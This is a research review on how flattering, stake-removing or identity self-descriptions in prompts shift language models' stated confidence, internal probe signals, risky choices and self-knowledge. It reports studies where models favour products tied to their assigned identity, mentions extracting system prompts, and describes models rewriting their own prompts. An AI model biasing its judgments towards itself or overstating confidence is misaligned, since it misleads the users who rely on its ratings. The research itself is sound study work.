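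## Studies of what changes inside the model

Telling a model that it is an expert could raise its stated confidence in two ways. The description might change the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, or the estimate might stay the same while the model reports a higher number. Users would see the same "90%" in both cases, but in the second, the original estimate is still inside the model, and a developer might be able to recover it.

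When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine whether a self-description changes the model's internal estimate that its answer is right or only the confidence it states. They can look at the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. Suppose a pattern in the activations predicts whether the model's answers will be right. If "You are an expert" shifts that pattern towards "right" while accuracy stays the same, the estimate has changed. If stated confidence rises without a shift in the pattern, only the report has changed.

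### Finding accuracy and confidence in the activations

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to look for both signals in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. Researchers choose the weights that work best on one set of questions and then test the probe on others. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers can compare two probes by the angle between their directions.

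Miao and Ungar found the accuracy signal by having the models solve each problem 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and training a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They found the confidence signal by asking the models to rate, without attempting a problem, their chance of solving it, and training a second probe to predict those ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

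The confidence and accuracy directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In a better test, the researchers deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they deleted the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

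Miao and Ungar conclude that these models contain good information about their own accuracy, but that it is not reflected in the confidence they state. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers, and these ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.554). Probes on its activations did better, with AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837. Because the stated confidence of such a model is already near its maximum, a flattering description could hardly raise it, even if the description changed the activations.

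Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy went from weakly aligned (a cosine of up to +0.26) to opposed (as low as −0.63) when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to cause the change, and a self-description might have a similar effect.

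### Steering stated confidence

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether a confidence direction affects what models say, Miao and Ungar steered the models by adding one to their activations. They computed it by subtracting the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases. The table shows average stated confidence on MMLU questions.

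| Model | Pushed down | No steering | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 60.0% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 48.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.2% | 66.6% | 77.0% |

The models rated their confidence separately from solving the problems. Stated confidence can therefore change a lot while the answers stay the same, although it changed much less in Qwen. When the researchers steered a model that was solving and rating in the same response, accuracy fell as they increased the steering strength.

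They also used steering to improve calibration. For each question, the accuracy probe predicted the chance of a correct answer, and steering then moved the model's stated confidence towards that prediction. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. Some of this improvement comes from fitting the probe and the steering strength on questions with known answers, an advantage the unsteered models did not have.

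The prompts used to derive the steering direction included self-descriptions. Miao and Ungar added notes such as "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" and "You are a capable mathematical problem solver" to get a wide range of confidence. Seven of the ten notes began with a statement that the model was making important decisions. Six of these continued with a request for caution or honesty and were meant to produce low or moderate confidence. The seventh continued with a warning against giving right answers with low confidence and was meant to produce confidence of 80% to 95%. The instruction that followed the statement about stakes therefore probably affected the model's confidence more than the stakes did.

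The steering direction is harder to interpret because high-confidence and low-confidence cases tended to come from different notes, so it may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious. The models also read the notes only when asked for a rating, not when solving problems, so the experiment did not test whether being told they were capable would also have changed the accuracy signal.

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with an internal measure, token probability, under praise. On their ten-point scale, average stated confidence was 8.43 with the ordinary prompt, 8.81 after praise and 8.65 after irrelevant remarks, so the content of the praise added only about 0.15 points. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13 after praise and to 0.18 after irrelevant remarks. The weaker correlation suggests that stated confidence moved away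 from the internal measure, but the comparison doesn't include average token probability, which could also have risen.

### When the model forms its confidence

Another way to separate the two explanations is to look at when the model estimates its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models compute their confidence while answering, store it in the activations just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked. A language model processes text from left to right, so later text cannot change activations it has already computed.

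A researcher could therefore place "You are an expert" either before the question or between the answer and the request for confidence. In the later position, the description cannot change the estimate the model has already stored. If it raises stated confidence as much there as it does before the question, the increase must come from the reporting stage or from a fresh assessment of the answer. If it raises stated confidence only when placed before the question, it probably affects the estimate or the answer itself.

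Other work has begun to identify the components of a model that inflate its stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located such components in a small Qwen model and repeated the search with three other wordings of the confidence question. Between six and eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. Praise could also act through these components, but changing the wording of the question does not test that.

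### Confidence in one's own answers

Models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. The table shows how much higher the models' confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

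| Way of asking | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "True" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal label, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The researchers call this an ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models. With verbal labels, the gap was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result, because models would have preferred the user's answers.

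The researchers put all four options of each multiple-choice question into the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. Attributing an answer to a model was enough to make the model surer of it, even if it might never have given that answer. The wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for part of the gap.

This bias matters for self-descriptions because they also tell the model who is speaking. If "You are an expert" works by making the speaker seem reliable, it should raise confidence in answers in the assistant's turn but have little effect on confidence in the same answers in the user's turn. If it raises both equally, it has probably just made the model rate answers higher in general. The bias also complicates the persona experiment in which Xu and colleagues asked how a third person would do.

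As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 percentage points across the six open models, depending on how they were asked, and it needs no retraining or access to activations.

However, almost any reduction in confidence would improve the scores on their test. Only one option in four is right, so average confidence should be 25%. It was between about 50% and 79% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 34% and 61% for answers in the user's turn. The researchers measured ECE and the Brier score but not discrimination, so the remedy may mainly lower confidence by a similar amount for every answer.

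They also found that a larger share of the miscalibration comes from training. Turning a base model, which continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. Most of the overconfidence is therefore present before a developer adds any description.

### Stakes and fear as internal directions

A description that removes the stakes might act on a different signal, which represents how much a decision matters. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the model's activations over 50 high-stakes prompts, such as one about whether to leave an abusive partner, and subtracted the average over 50 low-stakes prompts. Adding the resulting direction made answers to minor questions more cautious, and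 subtracting it made answers to serious questions more direct.

The evidence consists of a few examples, and some of them suggest that steering damaged the answers. When asked whether to walk or stretch, the steered model gave careful advice about buying a laptop. In another example, subtracting the stakes direction produced the nearly meaningless "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances". The researchers did not measure confidence or accuracy, or compare the direction with a random one. Words like "carefully" may also have become more common because high-stakes prompts cover different topics. The study makes a stakes direction plausible, and a next step would be to test whether "This is only a game" moves activations along it.

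In related work on emotion, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced fear in small open models, either with a prompt or by steering, and then offered them gambles. Prompted fear often made the models extremely averse to risk, and Qwen3-8B almost stopped gambling. In models that reason before answering, steering towards fear distorted choices more gradually. A prompt that names an emotion may lead a model to overact it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifted how readily a vision-language model judged something dangerous (its decision criterion). Such a shift need not make the model better or worse at recognising danger.

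### Describing a risk-taker and taking risks

Changing what a model says about its attitude to risk does not always change its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models filled in personality and risk questionnaires and played two games in which they chose how much risk to take, one with cards and one with a balloon that could burst. The researchers built steering directions from several sources and counted how often each had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

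| Source of the direction | Changed choices in the games | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or personalities | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in the games | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Directions built from descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers but did not make them take more risk. Instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed these cues, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. By combining two directions, they also moved a model's self-reports and choices in opposite ways in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues' slot-machine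 study also linked internal features to risky and safe choices.

These results seem to conflict with those of Okada and colleagues, who found that plain labels of risk tolerance strongly changed behaviour in a foraging game. They used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and put the label in the prompt. A steering direction keeps only the average difference between descriptions, while a prompt lets the model use the exact words when it makes its choice. This difference is unlikely to fully explain the conflict, because Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar pattern when they prompted their own models.

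Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found evidence that models refer back to the persona's text when they choose. They asked whether a persona's attitude to risk also changes choices unrelated to risk. In one example, the model chooses between phone cases that differ only in colour for a user who likes or dislikes risk. It tended to pick the vivid tangerine case for risk-loving users and the muted pewter one for cautious users.

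Because a model might reasonably guess that bold people like bold colours, the researchers added a sentence saying that the user had no preference either way. They tested five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 constructed scenarios. Changing the persona's main trait still noticeably shifted the unrelated choice in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, it did so in at most 3.6% of scenarios.

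The models usually understood the neutral sentence. In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, they reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy but still changed their choices with the persona. The persona also distorted decisions about money. When the volatile fund's brochure was vivid and the stable fund's was muted, a risk-loving persona raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points compared with a cautious persona. With the colours swapped, the increase was 69.5 points, even though the prompt had said that the colours were random. Three of the five models accounted for most of this gap.

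To find out how the persona affected the unrelated choice, Ren and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier parts of a text. Blocking attention to the risk description while the model compared the options cut the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%, but it also removed almost all of the persona's intended effect on risky choices. The models seem to use the description each time they choose, and in the same way whether or not it is relevant.

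Describing a model as a wealthy investor may therefore change its confidence as well as its bets. Adding "your knowledge is the same as before" may not prevent this, even if the model can repeat the sentence correctly. Stating a definite value worked better for colours, but doing so for confidence would mean telling the model what number to give.

### Role-play or changed belief

On the role-play reading, the model's own estimate survives the description. On the changed-belief reading, the description alters it.

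In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for role-play. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They put some of the training questions after an instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was expected to give. They then gave the model conversations in which it appeared to claim to be conscious, or to teach the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god.

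After these conversations, the probe labelled true answers about the topic as false and false ones as true. Answers to general science questions changed little. In the conversation about chakras, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

When the conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the activations flipped each time the speaker changed. This fits a change of role better than a change of belief, because beliefs do not normally reverse with every turn. Reading an openly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect, which suggests that playing a part matters more than reading about one. For these reasons, Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation.

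One argument for the changed-belief reading is that, under the role, the internal pattern that had separated true from false reversed along with the model's answers. If the model kept no other record of the truth, it had no separate belief during that conversation, and calling the change a role makes no practical difference. However, the probe measures only one direction, so it cannot rule out that the original information survived elsewhere. Internal confidence can also affect behavior, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that steering Gemma towards confidence made it abstain less.

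The role-play reading currently has more support as an explanation of stated confidence. Stated confidence and the accuracy signal lie in largely separate directions, praise weakens the link between stated confidence and token probability, and moving an answer from one speaker's turn to another changes confidence without changing the answer. But role-play does not explain why criticism and nonsense raised stated confidence in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, since a model playing an incompetent character should have sounded less sure.

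Personas with little knowledge may offer a clearer test than flattering ones. Basil and colleagues found that some models gave more wrong answers when told to be a four-year-old. If a probe on an open model still picked out the right answer while the model gave a childish wrong one, the model would still have the knowledge. If the probe also failed, the model might have lost access to the answer, or the persona might have changed what the probe measures. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so researchers need to recheck a probe against right and wrong answers under each new description.

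Model size could also affect the results. Lampinen and colleagues saw the largest shifts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat smaller ones in the 12-billion version and little change in the 4-billion one. Miao and Ungar found their separate directions in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might adapt more of its internal state to a description, including its estimate of its own accuracy.

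## Self-descriptions in deployed prompts and in prompts that models write for themselves

The personas used in experiments may differ greatly from the prompts that deployed assistants receive. Companies publish some of their system prompts, users extract others, and researchers have had models write prompts for themselves. These prompts can show how common self-descriptions are and where they come from, but measuring how self-descriptions affect confidence or betting would take a controlled comparison.

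### What companies tell their assistants

Anthropic's published prompts give the model's name, its maker and its place in the product range. The pages have titles in several languages, but the prompts are in English. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as "the most intelligent generally available model". The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) uses a more modest description, "a powerful model for complex challenges".

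These lines are flattering, but unlike "You are a world-class expert", they are in the third person and appear among product facts that Claude may need "in case the person asks". The model therefore has less reason to treat them as a role to play. They also mostly compare Claude with other models. The most intelligent model available can still get most questions on a hard test wrong, so the description is better evidence that Claude will outperform other models than that a particular answer is correct.

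Claims about rank also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) includes a prompt dated 28 May that describes Opus 4.8 as "the most advanced model publicly available". Twelve days later, Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5, which made the description false even though Opus 4.8's ability had not changed.

The Opus 5 prompt also has instructions that should limit confidence. If Claude is unsure of something it recalls, it should say so and suggest a web search. On financial and legal questions, it should give facts "rather than confident recommendations" and mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. A passage on children's medicines warns that a small error can cause real harm, and nothing in the prompt suggests that errors have no consequences. These instructions could counteract any effect of the compliment on confidence.

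Anthropic publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these releases, notes that the company does not publish the prompts for its coding and office-work products. The published prompts also do not apply to the API, which developers and most researchers use to access the models, so experiments run through it usually test models without this text.

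Much of what outsiders know about other assistants' prompts comes from getting a model to output its prompt, which is called extraction. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) report in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that GPT-4o output a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Extracted text can be incomplete or include passages that were not in the actual prompt.

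In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analysed 1,309 published and extracted prompts. Text about the model's role or identity made up more than 25% of the segments in general-purpose prompts and more than 40% in prompts for single-purpose chatbots. This category includes "helpful assistant" and "customer service representative" as well as grander roles, so the figures do not measure flattery. The sample is also uneven, since 1,107 of the prompts came from one online collection of custom chatbots.

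Some of this wording probably comes from vendors' advice, such as Anthropic's recommendation to assign the model a role. However, expert roles do not reliably make factual answers more accurate. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts.

Companies can also change a description within days. In July 2025 xAI deleted a line from its Grok assistant's prompt describing Grok as having "a fantastic sense of dry humor". Two studies of the same product run a week apart could therefore test different self-descriptions.

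### The force of one identity line

Even a line that only names the model can change its judgments. Lehr and colleagues gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "hate", and asked them to write one of two model names after each. The score is the share of words that a model sorted in its own favour, so 50% means no preference. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Condition | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
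|---|---|---|
| Public website | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| API, no identity line | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| API, told it was ChatGPT | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| API, told it was the rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference followed the identity in the prompt, whether or not that identity was true. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference reversed when the prompt said the model was Claude, but only fell to near 50% when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented model with no reputation that the models could have learned.

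The effect may be weaker than these percentages make it look. Without an identity line, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.46 across chats, close to the maximum of 0.5. This implies that in most chats it gave nearly all the good words to one name and nearly all the bad words to the other, and that the favoured name varied from chat to chat. The identity line may have determined a choice that was otherwise close to random, which is easier than reversing a firm preference.

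Ratings of products and people are a better guide to the practical effect. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model rated a chatbot built on GPT 4.77 and one built on Gemini 4.61. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

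Lehr and colleagues argue that neither priming nor role-play explains the results. The line "You are not ChatGPT" also names ChatGPT but did not produce the same preference for GPT, which is good evidence against priming. Their evidence against role-play is weaker. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the preference, but a model could be playing ChatGPT without recognising that its word choices are biased.

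The safety ratings come closest to measuring confidence, because the model judges how reliable a product built on "itself" would be. But the experiments did not measure the model's stated probability that an answer was right, or compare any rating with accuracy. They do show that research on flattering prompts needs to separate identity from praise. Adding "You are ChatGPT, a brilliant chemist" to an empty prompt changes both the model's identity and its supposed ability, so the comparison prompt also needs to include the name.

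### Prompts that models write to become happier

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds. In a third of them, the instruction was to "create a version of yourself that is happier".

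Stroganov used a language model to split the 18 final prompts from these runs into short statements and sort them into those that embrace something good, such as curiosity or playfulness, and those that release the prompted model from a pressure, such as having to prove itself. The table combines each model's three runs.

| Model | Goods embraced | Pressures released | Share of goods | Length of final prompts (words) |
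|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 12 | 82% | 70–287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 14 | 73% | 8–203 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 0 | 100% | 85–147 |
| GPT-5.1 | 294 | 114 | 72% | 889–2,813 |
| Grok-4 | 52 | 1 | 98% | 39–104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62 | 12 | 84% | 350–410 |

About 79% of all the statements embraced a good. GPT-5.1 wrote three quarters of the statements that released a pressure, mainly because its prompts were so long. Such statements made up 28% of the statements in its prompts, about the same share as in Claude Sonnet's (27%).

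The models also wrote prompts with different ideas of what is good. The Claude models' prompts emphasised curiosity, honesty and clarity. One of Sonnet's prompts shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompts by GPT-4o and Grok-4 leaned towards contentment and play, and one of Grok's final prompts described "an AI of serene joy and resilient harmony".

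In the prompts it wrote for itself, GPT-5.1 included permissions such as "You are not a test you must pass" and "there is no scoreboard". The longest prompt described a sense that "nothing essential is at stake in any single exchange", which is close to a stakes-removing description. In context, that line concerns the model's peace of mind rather than the consequences of a wrong answer. But a model could treat it as permission to guess, even on a question about a drug dose, where the user has as much at stake as before.

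The instruction asked the models to explore which framings felt better and told them that "Contentment is valid", so it invited reassurance. GPT-5.1 wrote no such permissions in the other runs, where the models were free to do as they liked or had to create a "better" version of themselves. These results therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 tends to dismiss stakes when left alone.

The runs that aimed for a better version produced more flattering claims about ability. GPT-4o called itself a "next-generation AI assistant", and Gemini called itself a "High-Fidelity Cognitive Co-Processor". Stroganov then had models compare answers written under successive versions of their prompts, without telling them which was which. In all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, the verdict changed with the order of the answers, so the new wording made no detectable difference. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer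 eight times and the newer one's three times. Each model judged its own answers, so these results do not measure accuracy.

Some models also wrote about uncertainty. One of Claude Opus's prompts included "Be willing to say 'I don't know'", which could directly affect how often a model abstains. Each Claude model and GPT-5.1 stated acknowledging uncertainty as a value in six to nine of their nine runs, while GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini each did so in only one. Stroganov mostly analysed what the prompts contained and did not test their effect on calibration. The differences between models are tentative because there were only three runs per model and instruction.

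### How much models know about themselves

A developer might ask a model for an accurate description of itself, hoping to avoid empty flattery. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can provide one. They ran 12 model configurations through nine evaluations, including one that measured how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates of these behaviors in different situations, and to answer the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

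| Information given to the model | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself did not make predictions of its behaviour more accurate, even when it was shown the exact questions. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did (the correlations between predicted and actual rates were 0.35 and 0.24, respectively). Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

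When asked about "you", models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. These more favourable answers were no better at identifying the situations where the model behaves badly, just as a uniform rise in confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The evaluation most relevant to calibration measured ability. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.43 when models predicted their own accuracy and 0.40 when they predicted that of AI in general. However, the models mostly found the same subjects hard, so they differed little in ways that self-knowledge could explain. They also predicted average rates rather than their confidence in single answers, so the results do not rule out that confidence stated for a single answer is useful.

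### Whether a self-description can reproduce behaviour

A self-description could capture a model's preferences even if it is too general to predict the model's behaviour in each situation. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested this by putting self-descriptions written by ten models into other models' prompts. They compared the models' choices on 110 two-option questions, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one in a headline. Two models have a similarity score of 1 when their rates of choosing each option match on every question.

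Two runs of the same model had a similarity score of 0.979, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. Giving one model's self-description to other models did not make them more similar to the model that wrote it on average, and the researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.01 from any self-description they tested in the system prompt. In one case, a self-description by DeepSeek-V3 lowered another model's similarity to DeepSeek-V3 from 0.886 to 0.831. Descriptions of 100 words and 2,000 words both failed to increase similarity.

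The models could reproduce another model's choices when given more specific text. A list of that model's answers to the same 110 questions raised similarity to between 0.955 and 0.960. Babu and colleagues also gave some models an explicit policy about what to prefer. The policy text raised another model's similarity by 0.198, and a self-description written by a model following the policy raised it by 0.185. These gains are not directly comparable with those from ordinary self-descriptions, because the policies had moved the target further from the models' usual choices, leaving more room for improvement.

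These results fit the experiments on bets, where personas that named an attitude to risk changed choices much more than general descriptions of personality did. A self-description seems to transfer behaviour when it contains a clear rule for the choice. A statement like "I value careful and honest thinking" does little to help a model choose between a rounded figure and an exact one, and it may be no more helpful for choosing between 70% and 90% confidence.

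Ordinary self-descriptions still changed models' choices. When a model's own description was in its prompt, the similarity between its choices and its usual ones fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated prose of about the same length, on topics such as everyday scenes, shifted choices only modestly less on average. Much of the change therefore seems to come from adding text of any kind to the prompt, just as adding a remark about a toaster raised stated confidence.
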